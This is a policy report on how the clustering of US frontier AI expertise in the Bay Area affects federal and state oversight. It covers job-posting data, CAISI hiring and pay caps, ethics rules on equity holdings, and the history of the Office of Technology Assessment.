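# Geographic concentration of AI expertise and regulators' capacity to oversee frontier systems

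## Where frontier AI expertise is and what overseeing it requires

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the United States, the people who build, test and secure them work in a few metropolitan areas, especially the San Francisco Bay Area. The public bodies that help oversee these systems are mostly based elsewhere, with federal agencies in and around Washington, D.C., and state agencies in capitals such as Sacramento and Albany. An agency that wants to test a model, or verify a company's claims about one, needs some of the same experts the company needs. It is hard to establish empirically whether distance from these experts weakens American oversight, because low government pay, narrow legal powers and weak political support could each also leave an agency understaffed.

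A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier AI systems, though statutes set their own thresholds for which companies they cover. Frontier expertise means hands-on skill in training, testing or securing these systems, which is much rarer than general AI skill. An AI hub is a metropolitan area whose share of AI jobs, firms and research is far larger than its share of the population.

### What the maps of AI work count

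The most detailed recent map comes from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Its *Mapping the AI economy* (2025) scored 195 metropolitan areas on 14 measures of talent, innovation and business adoption, then sorted them into six tiers. Only San Francisco and San Jose, the two Bay Area metros, reached the top tier, "Superstars". Another 28, including New York, Boston, Seattle and Washington, were "Star Hubs", the second tier. The Bay Area had 13% of all AI-related job postings. Dallas Innovates' *Dallas-Fort Worth Metro Named ‘AI Star Hub’ in Brookings Report* puts its share of US metropolitan employment at 2.7%, so it advertised AI jobs at nearly five times the rate its size would predict. The top two tiers together had 67% of the postings, a figure from the study that Starner also cites in *AI & THE WORKFORCE*.

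The Bay Area's 13 per cent share is lower than its reputation suggests, partly because of what counts as an AI job. CBS News' *Job listings looking for people with AI skills are rising fast* noted that Brookings took its postings from Lightcast, a labour-market data firm. According to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026), Lightcast counts any posting that mentions at least one AI-related skill. Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the firm tracks more than 300 such skills, including ChatGPT. A bank's advertisement for an analyst who knows ChatGPT therefore counts as much as a developer's advertisement for someone to run a large training job. The data also cover only jobs advertised online, so they would miss a well-known researcher whom a developer recruits by telephone.

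The other common measures are biased in their own ways. Profile counts depend on the skills and job histories that workers list on sites such as LinkedIn. Counts of conference papers measure research and favour places with strong universities. Patent counts reflect what firms choose to protect, while counts of startups and venture deals reflect where money is invested. The same metro area can look quite different on each measure. Dallas-Fort Worth, thirteenth in the Brookings ranking, had 22,043 AI postings in 2024, 7,838 workers with AI skills in their online profiles, 816 AI patents, 344 AI startups and 49 papers at top conferences, according to Dallas Innovates. An agency looking for people who have published on how models behave would find far fewer in Dallas than the number of postings suggests.

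Patent data hint that the more novel AI work is done closer to the coasts. *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2025) separates "disruptive" AI patents, which bear on complex mental work, from "consolidating" ones, which bear on physical and routine tasks. Disruptive patents made up a larger share of the mix in coastal innovation hubs, while consolidating patents made up a larger share in Midwestern states. Because this compares the mix within each state, it is weak evidence about where the most inventors live.

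Earlier Brookings studies found the same broad pattern with different cut-offs. *The geography of AI* (2021) used seven measures covering federal contracts, papers, patents, job postings, profiles and startups, and found that the Bay Area and 13 "early adopter" metros had over half of the country's AI activity. *New data shows that without intervention, generative AI jobs will continue to cluster* (2023) looked only at generative AI, the branch that includes chatbots and image generators. It found that nearly a quarter of job postings from the year to July 2023 were in the Bay Area, and over 60% were in ten metros. The Bay Area's share of AI jobs of every kind was 13% in the 2025 study, which suggests that a new and specialised skill clusters more tightly than a general one, although the two figures come from different years.

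The newest counts cover workers rather than job postings. *Bay Area's AI Job Growth Offsets Broader Tech Pullback* (2026), by the commercial property firm CBRE, uses LinkedIn data and gives 98,699 workers with AI skills in the Bay Area in June 2026, 67,949 in the New York area, 41,591 in Seattle and 33,515 in Washington. Those four markets have 37% of the US total, which would put the Bay Area's share at about 15%. Fortune (2026) reported from the same CBRE research that New York had passed the Bay Area in tech workers of all kinds, by 394,300 to 375,730, after the Bay Area lost 23,900 of them between 2022 and 2025. Yet the Bay Area added more than 20,000 AI jobs in the latest year. An agency's trouble hiring ordinary software engineers would therefore be poor evidence about the effect of AI hubs.

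### Where the developers and their testers are

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses a narrower definition in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*. The paper separates the technical workers who develop AI from the much larger number of people with some AI skill. Even that technical workforce is far larger than the group with frontier expertise. Most machine-learning engineers have never trained a model across thousands of chips or spent weeks testing whether one could help with a cyberattack. None of the counts above isolates the people who have, so their employers' locations have to serve as a proxy.

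Frontier AI has few large employers. Brookings estimated that about five to eight companies were large enough to fall under the main duties of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, and named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists its principal executive offices in San Francisco, where OpenAI also has its headquarters. Google and Meta are based about an hour's drive south, and Microsoft is based outside Seattle. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though its parent company is Californian. Firms below the frontier are also concentrated in California, which had 35 of the 43 American companies on Forbes magazine's 2023 list of 50 promising AI firms, according to Axios' *AI boom's big winners are all in four states* (2023).

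Third-party evaluators, which test models or review developers' safety claims independently of the developer and the government, are also concentrated near the developers. METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, is in Berkeley, across the bay from San Francisco. Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that might work against their users, is also in Berkeley. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, started in London. Washington has no evaluator of comparable standing in frontier testing, so a federal agency hiring from this small field is usually considering people who live in Berkeley or London.

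AI investment is more geographically concentrated than AI jobs. CBRE's *Which markets have the most Tech Talent specializing in Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) estimates that the Bay Area has received 80% of US venture capital for AI since 2020. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the annual statistical survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, puts private AI investment in California at $218 billion in 2025, over 75% of the national total.

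### Why Washington also ranks high

University of Maryland researchers reported figures that seem to contradict the evidence above. The District of Columbia, Maryland and Virginia together had 12.65% of US AI job postings, second only to California's 19.03%, according to Maryland Today's *Where Are the New AI Jobs?*. Working with the job-data company LinkUp and the consultancy Outrigger Group, the researchers used a language model to identify postings that require AI skills. They reported an accuracy above 90% against human checks and said that the usual keyword searches could produce up to 70% false positives. *AI Jobs Grow Beyond Established Hubs* reports that California's share fell from 26% in 2018 to 19% in 2023, while the capital region's rose from 7% to 13%.

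Other counts put Washington lower, though still near the top.

| What the count covers | Bay Area or California | Washington area | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US AI postings, 2023 | California: 19.03% | D.C., Maryland and Virginia: 12.65% | Maryland Today |
| Share of US AI postings, 2025 | California: 17.2% | D.C., Maryland and Virginia: 7.5% | Stanford HAI |
| Workers with AI skills, June 2026 | Bay Area: 98,699 | Washington metro: 33,515 | CBRE |
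| Private AI investment, 2025 | California: $218 billion | D.C., Maryland and Virginia: about $3 billion | Stanford HAI |

Some of the gap between 12.65% and 7.5% comes from method and date. The Maryland team used a much stricter definition, which classed 0.56% of American postings as AI jobs, compared with 2.6% under Lightcast's skill list in 2025. Counting only the metro area, without the rest of Virginia and Maryland, also gives a smaller figure. In the Maryland team's data for January 2025, metropolitan Washington ranked fifth for AI openings (Axios, 2025). New York ranked first with nearly 1,995, followed by Seattle with 1,472 and San Jose with 1,228, according to a companion item on Seattle (Axios, 2025).

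The Maryland finding is compatible with all of this. Stanford HAI's figures show the same long decline in California's share, from over 25% in 2012. A hub's share can fall while its workforce grows if the workforce elsewhere grows faster, and businesses across the country have begun to use AI. The kind of work the new jobs involve is what matters for oversight. The Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Smith School Revolutionizes AI Job Tracking with AI-Powered Tool* (2024) attributes Washington's rank to federal agencies and to defence and aerospace contractors that have adopted AI. CBRE's industry breakdown is consistent with this explanation. It places 31% of Washington's AI workers in professional and business services, the highest proportion in any market it lists, and 52% of the Bay Area's in the technology industry. The agencies may account for less of the hiring than their contractors.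 Nationally, 1.7% of job postings in public administration listed AI skills in 2025, compared with 6.5% in professional, scientific and technical services.

A federal agency in Washington has tens of thousands of people with AI skills within commuting distance. They fit models to satellite images, build fraud detectors and install chatbots for government departments, which is the right experience for many public jobs. Few of them are likely to have worked inside a frontier developer, so Washington probably lacks frontier expertise even though it has plenty of general AI skill.

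### Why the work clusters

An engineer in San Francisco can change employers without moving house, and an employer there can replace an engineer within weeks. Workers and employers benefit from being near each other, which is why economists say that a large local job market attracts more of both. In 2023, Brookings gave the need for large pools of specialised talent as one reason that digital industries stay in a few hubs. It cited work by the Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that most disruptive technologies of the previous 20 years had remained highly concentrated in the places where they began.

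Another reason is that much of what a training team knows never reaches a paper, such as which warning signs in a long run matter, what to try when a model stops improving, and how a test result can mislead. People pass this knowledge on by working together, and take it with them when they leave. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used about 535 million employment records to build yearly networks of moves between firms from 2010 to 2022. In the American network for 2022, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Apple were the most central. Across the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia together, the top tenth of firms received 73% of AI hires that year, up from 55.8% in 2010.

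Li and colleagues also estimated how much past hiring helps a firm hire again. In their model, a firm's ability to attract new hires grows with its accumulated AI hires raised to some power. At a power of exactly 1, a firm with twice the past hires gets twice the new ones. They estimated a power of 1.046 for American AI jobs, which gives that firm about 3% more than twice the new hires. For other jobs, the power was below 1. The advantage in AI hiring is small, but it compounds. Leading firms could still lose their position, however. About 27% of the firms at the core of the American AI network dropped out of it from one year to the next, compared with under 10% in the network for other jobs.

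The study supports the claim that people take know-how with them when they change employers, and that a growing share of these people work for a time at a few companies. It measures concentration by employer rather than by city, and its data end in 2022, before the largest recent growth in frontier development. It covers only moves between firms, so it cannot show how often people move into government.

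Capital and computing are the remaining factors that draw frontier expertise to the hubs, although the data centres themselves are scattered. Starner lists Microsoft's complex of more than $3 billion in southeast Wisconsin and a $15 billion commitment by Amazon in northwest Indiana. Living near a data centre doesn't give researchers access to it. They get access through an employer that can pay for it, and the employers that can pay for a frontier training run have their research staff in the hubs. Brookings drew a related distinction in 2023 between adapting an existing model, which is cheap and can happen almost anywhere, and training a new foundation model, which tends to stay in the leading hubs because of the cost, talent and computing it needs. This is also the simplest explanation of how AI jobs can spread across the country while frontier expertise stays in the hubs.

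Academic AI training is less concentrated on the West Coast than AI employment. An earlier CSET mapping of AI hubs placed 53% of the top AI universities in the eastern half of the country and 27% in the western half, but found 41% of AI employment on the West Coast and 23% on the East Coast. Some graduates evidently move west for work. A Washington agency could try to recruit them first, but they would not yet have the experience the agency lacks, because people gain it in the jobs these graduates would otherwise have taken.

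### Hiring, evaluation and audit

Oversight capacity is the staff, money, access and legal powers that a public body has for checking AI systems and their developers. Overseeing frontier developers involves three tasks, which require different parts of that capacity.

The other two tasks depend on hiring. An oversight body has to find people with the skills it needs, assess them, make an offer they will accept, and keep them long enough for the work to benefit. This requires a competitive salary, which federal pay limits make difficult, and a hiring process fast enough that candidates don't take other jobs first. The body also needs someone already on staff who can tell whether a candidate has strong skills or just speaks well. Finally, it needs workable conflict-of-interest rules, because many of the best candidates own shares in the companies they would be examining.

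Evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do and how it behaves. To test whether a new model can break into a company network, for example, a government team would build a practice network of known difficulty and give the model an attacker's tools, many attempts and enough computing time. The team would then read the records of failed attempts, because a failure caused by a crashed tool is not evidence of the model's limits. Finally, it would compare the result with those of earlier models and human experts. An inexperienced team will tend to get too low a score at each step, and may conclude that a model is safe when the test was poorly set up. Evaluation therefore depends more on frontier expertise than any other part of oversight does. It also requires access to the model, preferably before release and with the developer's safeguards switched off. Most of that access can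 be provided over a network connection, so the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre has no technical need to be in the same city as the developer for most tests.

An audit checks a developer's or user's records, claims and practices against a rule or standard. If a developer has promised to run certain safety tests before every release, an auditor asks for the test records, compares their dates with the release date and interviews the staff who signed off on them. The auditor needs a rule specific enough that a violation can be identified, a legal right to see the records, and investigators and lawyers as well as engineers. Without such a rule there is little to audit, and before SB 53, as Brookings observed, the governance of frontier AI rested largely on voluntary commitments. Much audit work requires general AI skill and investigative experience, and the Washington area has plenty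 of both. Frontier expertise becomes necessary when the auditor must judge whether the tests themselves were good.

### How clustering could weaken an overseer

Clustering most obviously affects public hiring through pay. The average tech wage in the Bay Area is $195,142, the highest in North America according to CBRE, and that average includes many people who have never worked on a frontier system. Rival firms in the same city bid against each other for candidates who face high rents. The US government tries to account for location through locality pay, a percentage added to base salaries according to where the job is. But location explains only part of the gap between private and public pay, because a developer would pay a scarce researcher well in Omaha too. When a candidate turns down a public job over money, the refusal is evidence about clustering only to the extent that location raised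 the private offer.

Unwillingness to move is a cleaner test of whether distance is the obstacle, since it concerns only place. A researcher who leaves San Francisco for a two-year post in Washington also leaves the local market where they would have found their next job, and a partner may have to do the same. The agency can avoid the problem by allowing remote work or opening an office in the hub. If it does and the posts stay empty, distance was not the main obstacle.

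Methods in this field change within months, so someone who left a developer two years ago has outdated knowledge of how it works. The findings of Li and colleagues make it plausible that an agency that rarely hires from the leading firms will fall behind, but they do not show that physical distance is the cause. A government tester in a San Francisco office still cannot see a company's internal runs. Living nearby may help through gossip, seminars and old colleagues, but a steady flow of recent hires, or a right to inspect, would probably do more to keep a team current.

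Finally, candidates' ties to industry can weaken oversight. If a handful of firms have trained nearly everyone with frontier expertise, an agency that hires such people is hiring former employees of the companies it oversees, who may hope to return. This creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. The number of employers matters more here than their location, because the same five to eight companies spread across as many states would produce much the same conflicts of interest. Proximity adds social ties through shared friends and neighbourhoods. An agency that opens an office in the hub to solve its recruitment problem may therefore make its independence harder to defend.

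Relocating regulators would not fix other causes of weak oversight. Even excellent engineers working near a developer cannot test an unreleased model if the developer declines to share it and no law requires it to. Legislators can close an office or leave it without funds wherever its staff live. Regulators also depend on the national supply of experts. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, which makes hiring harder for every employer in the country.

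California's government is closer to the frontier developers than any other in the country, yet the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the state's law as taking a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than the bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the year before. That closeness may help explain the light touch. Tech.co's *California AI Bill Places New Requirements on Top Companies* counted 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies in the state, and reported Newsom's view that the law protected communities while letting the industry continue to thrive. A government with that many companies to lose has more reason than Utah's or New York's to be cautious about regulating them, though the committee's analysis and Newsom's statement fall well short of proving that this reason decided the outcome.

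## One federal hire: government pay and rules against a San Francisco offer

Suppose an engineer who tests models at a San Francisco developer wants to do the same work for the federal government. In early 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, advertised a similar job, "Member of Technical Staff" at its AI testing centre, now called CAISSI. NIST said the job involved building and running evaluations of American and foreign models, tracking AI progress and briefing officials.

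Applications closed on 23 February 2026, according to a copy of NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*. By 30 September, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed all six of the centre's teams as not hiring, without giving a reason. This section therefore assumes that the post reopens on the same terms.

### Federal pay in San Francisco and Washington

Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule (GS), a national scale of 15 grades with ten steps in each. The government adds locality pay to the base rate and then applies a cap. In 2026 the formula is:

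salary = the lower of base × (1 + locality rate) and $197,200

The cap equals the salary at level IV of the Executive Schedule, a separate pay scale for cabinet secretaries, agency heads and other senior appointees. Officials on that scale get no locality pay, according to the Federal Register (2026), so the cap is the same in San Francisco as in Omaha.

Base pay at the top grade, GS-15, runs from $126,384 to $164,301 in the Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table 2026-GS*. Locality pay adds 46.34% in the Bay Area (*Salary Table 2026-SF*) and 33.94% in the Washington area (*Salary Table 2026-DCB*). At step 1 in San Francisco, the salary is $126,384 × 1.4634, or $184,950, which is below the cap. At step 3 the same calculation gives $197,281, which the cap reduces to $197,200.

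| GS-15 step | San Francisco, before cap | San Francisco, actual | Washington, before cap | Washington, actual | San Francisco's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $184,950 | $184,950 | $169,279 | $169,279 | $15,671 |
| 3 | $197,281 | $197,200 | $180,565 | $180,565 | $16,635 |
| 4 | $203,446 | $197,200 | $186,207 | $186,207 | $10,993 |
| 5 | $209,612 | $197,200 | $191,850 | $191,850 | $5,350 |
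| 6 | $215,777 | $197,200 | $197,493 | $197,200 | $0 |
| 10 | $240,438 | $197,200 | $220,065 | $197,200 | $0 |

From step 6 upwards, the cap eliminates San Francisco's pay premium over Washington. At step 10, an employee in either city earns about 20% more than base pay, whatever the official locality rate. Someone who starts at step 1 and moves up on the normal timetable reaches the cap after two years in San Francisco and seven in Washington, so she would keep some of the premium for years. But an agency can start a well-qualified outsider at a higher step, and would have good reason to do so for an engineer from a frontier developer. The cap is therefore most likely to eliminate the premium for the people a testing team most wants.

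NIST has its own pay system, which replaces the 15 grades with five broad bands and ties raises to performance. The post covered bands IV and V, which correspond to GS-13 to GS-15 and pay $121,785 to $197,200 in Washington, according to NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System*. The system gives managers more discretion but has the same cap. In San Francisco, a senior engineer in band V would earn between $184,950 and $197,200, a range of $12,250. To enter that band, she would need a year's experience leading technical teams and projects. Otherwise she would be in band IV, where the maximum for non-supervisors is $197,200 in San Francisco and $187,093 in Washington, so the Bay Area post could still pay about $10,000 more.

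### What developers advertise

The closest private equivalent, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations*, pays $320,000 to $485,000 a year. The bottom of that range is $122,800 above the federal cap. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* lists $380,000 to $500,000. OpenAI's *Researcher, Loss of Control* (2026), advertised in March 2026, listed a lower range of $295,000 to $445,000 in estimated base salary, which still starts nearly $100,000 above the highest General Schedule salary.

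Little of this gap comes from how the government adjusts pay for location. Without the cap, a GS-15 at step 10 in San Francisco would earn $240,438, still $79,562 less than Anthropic's minimum. The same employee in Washington would earn $220,065 uncapped, so San Francisco's higher locality rate would add only about $20,000. Anthropic also lists one salary range for San Francisco and New York, which suggests it pays mainly for skill. But New York is also an expensive AI hub, so the advertisement doesn't show what Anthropic would pay in a cheaper city.

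Equity makes the difference larger and harder to measure. OpenAI offers it on top of the advertised salary without stating an amount. Shares normally vest over several years, so our engineer would probably give up some by leaving. Their value could also fall, whereas a federal salary is predictable. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, makes a much-quoted comparison between the federal cap and median pay of more than $500,000 for software engineers. The brief was written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. The median comes from Levels.fyi, a website that collects workers' reports of their pay. Because those figures usually include stock, the median is a fair guide to what someone gives up by leaving but a poor measure of the difference in salaries.

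Federal benefits make up some of the difference, though the pension would probably not help her. It normally requires five years of service, and NIST could extend this appointment to only four years without another competition.

The pay gap may widen in 2027. The White House planned to freeze most civilian pay while giving raises to law enforcement and the military (Federal News Network, 2026, *Trump officially plans for civilian federal pay freeze in 2027*). The president told the Speaker of the House that the freeze would not hurt recruitment or retention (Wagner, 2026, *Trump formally proposes pay freeze for most federal workers*). Members of both parties asked congressional leaders for a raise of at least 3.8% (Wagner, 2026, *Lawmakers call on leadership to override Trump's planned pay freeze*). A raise would help an engineer at the pay cap only if the cap rose too. Raising the cap by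 3.8% would give her about $7,500 more, or 6% of the difference between her federal salary and the bottom of Anthropic's range.

### From application to first day

The average federal hire took 101 days in fiscal year 2024, according to OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals*, which set a target of 80 days for 2026 and 2027. Agencies filling ordinary "competitive service" jobs must follow OPM's rules on eligibility and public vacancy announcements (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service*). OPM's Merit Hiring Plan of May 2025 was meant to shorten the process and test applicants' skills more directly.

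NIST did not have to rank the applicants or give veterans preference, because it used direct-hire authority, which agencies can use when there is a severe shortage of candidates. Our engineer would still have had to fit her career onto two pages, because NIST reviewed only the first two pages of any résumé. She would also have needed to show experience in "customer service", one of four general competencies that the government requires for information technology jobs.

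CAISSI employs only US citizens. A permanent resident who has spent ten years at American developers cannot take the job at any salary, while Anthropic sponsors visas and keeps an immigration lawyer to help with them. The citizenship rule matters more in frontier AI than in most fields because so many of its researchers come from abroad. The rule applies wherever they live, so it would still exclude them if they all moved to Washington.

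If she is a citizen, she doesn't have to move. NIST has CAISSI offices in Washington and downtown San Francisco, and an earlier vacancy, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, offered applicants either city. She would have to work in person, though other arrangements are possible for some forms of engagement. Anthropic expects its staff in an office at least a quarter of the time, and OpenAI wants the agent safety researcher there three days a week, so she would commute more for CAISSI than for her present employer.

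The candidate must then pass a drug test, and NIST must find that her record and conduct make her suitable for federal employment. A security clearance is a separate decision about whether she may see classified information. The advertisement did not list one as a condition, but CAISI works with national security agencies, and some of that work probably requires it. She could not get a clearance in advance, because an agency has to sponsor the application. Investigators then check her background, including debts, drug use and close contacts abroad. This can take months, or longer if she has lived or worked in several countries, although she could do unclassified work while she waits.

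NIST warned applicants that they might have to serve a one-year trial period, after which their employment would end unless the agency certified in writing that keeping them advanced the public interest.

### Her shares in the company

The federal conflict-of-interest law, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars an executive-branch employee from taking part personally and substantially in a particular official matter that would directly and predictably affect her own finances. It also counts the financial interests of her spouse, her minor children, and any company she is negotiating with for a job. A violation is a crime even if she takes no bribe and does not slant the result.

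Suppose she owns Anthropic shares and her team is about to test Anthropic's next model. Finding dangerous capabilities could delay the release and lower the value of her shares, so she would probably break the law by working on the test, even if she did it honestly. It is less clear whether she could test OpenAI's models, since a bad result for OpenAI may help Anthropic. She would have to disclose her holdings within 30 days of starting the job and every year after that.

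The simplest remedy is recusal, which means staying out of the matter. An employee in a large department can often do this without much loss. CAISI has only a handful of frontier developers to test, so recusal from one would remove a good part of her work, including the part she knows best.

She could instead sell her shares, which is easy if the company is listed, as Google is. Selling shares in a private company usually requires the company's consent or an organised sale, which she may have to wait for. If the government requires her to sell, she can apply beforehand for a certificate that postpones the capital gains tax, provided she reinvests in approved assets such as Treasury bonds or diversified funds. She would still miss any later rise in the share price, which for a frontier developer might be worth more than several years of federal salary.

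Officials can also grant a waiver if they judge that her interest is too small to affect her integrity. General exemptions cover small holdings of publicly traded stock. The limit has long been $15,000 in matters involving specific companies, and few engineers who joined a frontier developer early would have holdings that small.

Selling everything would not remove all the restrictions. A separate ethics rule normally bars new employees from working on matters involving a former employer for a year, unless an ethics official authorises the work. If NIST hired her for her knowledge of Anthropic's models, it might have to keep her from working on them for the first year of a four-year term. Another criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 209, bars her old employer from topping up her federal salary.

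Salvador and colleagues argue that having to sell equity makes experts from industry hesitate to join the government. They cite the ethics regulation rather than a survey of candidates, but the amounts involved make the claim plausible. The rules also protect the credibility of test results, since other developers would have little reason to trust a tester who owned part of a rival. Loosening them might help CAISI recruit her, but it could also make her findings easier to dismiss.

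### Ways round the ordinary rules

Agencies can use several exceptions for hard-to-fill jobs. Some speed up hiring and others raise pay, but only a few allow pay above $197,200. The amounts for senior officials come from FederalPay's *Executive & Senior Level Pay Tables*.

| Route | What it changes | Highest pay in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Special salary rates | Higher pay scales for jobs that are hard to fill | $197,200 |
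| Direct hire | No ranking of applicants or veterans' preference | No change to the pay limit |
| Excepted service | Recruitment outside the usual competitive process | No automatic change to the pay limit |
| NIST's own system | Performance pay within broad bands | $197,200 |
| Bonuses | Up to 25% of salary, or 50% with OPM's approval | $253,100 in total for the year |
| Senior Executive Service | Separate scale for senior managers | $228,000 |
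| Critical position pay | Higher salary for posts needing rare expertise | $253,100, or more if the president approves |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Temporary loan from an eligible organisation | Depends on the home organisation's salary |

Special salary rates can raise pay most at the bottom of the federal scale. *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent, but Can't Attract & Keep It*, from the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a fictional graduate who has a private offer of $145,000 and sees a federal job at $55,000. The federal salary is far enough below the cap for a special rate to make a real difference. A special rate would do nothing for a senior engineer already at the $197,200 cap.

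A bonus of 25% would bring our engineer's pay to $246,500. A larger bonus, which needs OPM's approval, would bring her to the $253,100 limit on total pay for the year. Critical position pay can raise her salary itself to the same amount, but the law allows only 800 such positions across the government, and each must be critical to an important part of the agency's mission. At $253,100 she would still earn $66,900 less than the bottom of Anthropic's range. Only presidential approval of a higher critical-pay rate could bring a regular federal salary close to the private offer.

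The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities, federally funded research centres, nonprofits and some other bodies, which can go on paying them while the agency shares the cost. A borrowed expert can therefore earn more than the General Schedule allows. Commercial developers are not eligible, so our engineer would first have to join an eligible organisation. The Berkeley evaluators METR and Redwood Research could lend staff if they meet the programme's conditions, so this route is more useful for reaching outside testers than developers' own staff. Borrowed staff remain subject to the conflict-of-interest law. In December 2025 CAISI also invited experts to work with it informally, as guest researchers or through nonprofits, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*.

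Agencies can also appoint "special government employees", who work up to 130 days a year and can keep their private jobs. Proposals for a reserve corps of technologists rely on this authority. The conflict-of-interest law still applies to these appointees, so an engineer employed by Anthropic could perhaps advise the government on buying software, but could hardly test Anthropic's models.

Salvador and colleagues propose a larger exception. The Pentagon can already hire a limited number of "highly qualified experts" outside the usual rules and pay them more than comparable employees. The brief recommends that Congress let other agencies each hire up to 20 AI experts on similar terms. Twenty specialists would be a substantial addition to a small testing team. The proposal would not address the engineer's shares or the citizenship requirement.

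### How much pay decides

The evidence that pay is decisive comes mostly from people who study or practise recruitment. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, private-sector recruiters interviewed by RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the government, strongly agreed that federal pay was insufficient. One recruiter said their company paid software engineers more than any GS-15 or senior federal executive could legally earn, and the advertised salaries above support this. But recruiters for private companies mostly meet people who are looking for private jobs. A better test would be to ask candidates who turned down federal AI posts whether more money would have changed their minds. Neither the RAND interviews nor the America First brief provides that evidence.

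CAISI has filled posts on these pay scales, so some people do accept less. Part of its work is hard to find elsewhere. Its staff test several developers' most capable models before release and study foreign systems, whereas an engineer at a developer works mainly on her employer's models. Salvador and colleagues also observe that many leading AI researchers choose employers for their mission and start-up atmosphere. The US Tech Force, a federal programme for technologists, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. That is good evidence that many people would consider government work, though expressing interest commits them to nothing and few are likely to have frontier expertise.

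The chance to serve the public helps the government recruit less in this field than in most. A tax lawyer who wants to do so will find few private employers that offer the same satisfaction as government work. Our engineer can work on AI safety at OpenAI or Anthropic and believe, perhaps rightly, that she does more good there because she can change a model before its release. CAISI has to persuade her that independence from the developer is worth giving up at least a third of her salary.

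It must also persuade her that the government is a dependable employer. In November 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy and OPM head Scott Kupor tried to persuade students at Texas Christian University to take government jobs, even though the administration had been cutting staff. Newhouse (2026) reported in *OPM’s federal hiring push runs up against young workers’ waning interest* that young people were losing interest in such jobs. Job security used to help make up for lower government pay, but a new employee in a probationary year after large cuts has less of it.

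When CAISI has a vacancy, pay is probably the biggest obstacle to hiring someone like her. The rules that protect its independence from industry come second, because she might have to either sell her shares and give up a large gain, or keep them and be barred from testing the models she knows best. Distance matters least, because she can take the job without leaving San Francisco.

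## The Office of Technology Assessment and the bodies that took over its work

The engineer in the last section had to join the government before it could use her knowledge. For more than twenty years, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) let Congress consult people like her while they kept their jobs in California, New Mexico or Massachusetts. This small agency produced technology assessments, which were expert studies for lawmakers that covered a technology's likely effects and the policy options.

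Congress created OTA in 1972 because legislators felt outmatched by the executive branch. Senator Edward Bartlett had complained in 1963 that committees judging a scientific programme too often relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money". The agency started with $2 million and 42 staff in fiscal year 1974 and had $21.3 million in 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (updated 2020). Congress capped its permanent staff at 143 for its last ten years, but temporary employees took the total higher. The American Institute of Physics counted 190 employees in *On the Edge* (1995). OTA produced about 750 publications, including background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. Congress stopped its funding, and the agency closed at the end of September 1995 (Leary, *Congress's Science Agency Prepares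 to Close Its Doors*, 1995).

### How OTA made an assessment

An assessment usually began with a conversation between OTA staff and congressional committee aides. Sometimes OTA suggested the study that the committee then "requested", as Warner (1984) noted in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, a critical paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The formal request had to come from a committee chair or from OTA's director or governing board. In practice the chair and the senior minority member usually asked together, according to OTA's *The Assessment Process*.

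OTA's staff checked that they had the resources, that they could add something useful and that interest in the subject was broad and bipartisan. The director then sent a proposal to the Technology Assessment Board, which had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and made the final decision. Its meetings averaged less than an hour, Warner found, and it usually approved proposals by acclamation because aides had settled any disagreements beforehand.

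Once the board agreed, OTA appointed a small team, typically a project director, a senior analyst and a research assistant. About 40% of its research staff were temporary employees recruited for particular studies. A panel of 12 to 20 scientists, engineers and representatives of industry, labour and consumer groups advised the team. The panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts, but did not vote on the conclusions. OTA wanted a wide range of views and kept responsibility for the findings. By contrast, the National Academies, the other main source of scientific advice to Congress, generally try to get a committee of experts to agree on a recommendation.

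While the panel advised, contractors analysed data and wrote case studies, and specialists attended workshops on narrower questions. The team then wrote a draft and sent it to as many as 100 outside reviewers. After revisions, the director gave the board the report with a memo that set out the reviewers' main criticisms and OTA's replies. The board took about two weeks to authorise publication. Each report took one to two years and, in the early 1980s, cost an average of $500,000. OTA completed 15 to 20 of them a year.

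Nearly 5,000 outsiders attended OTA's panels and workshops each year, about 25 for every employee. None of them had to move to Washington, accept a federal salary or sell their shares. OTA managed their conflicts of interest by inviting people with opposing interests and leaving the conclusions to its own staff. This worked only if the staff could tell when an expert was mistaken or self-serving, so OTA still had to hire well, and 58% of its research staff had doctorates.

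### The missile defence reports

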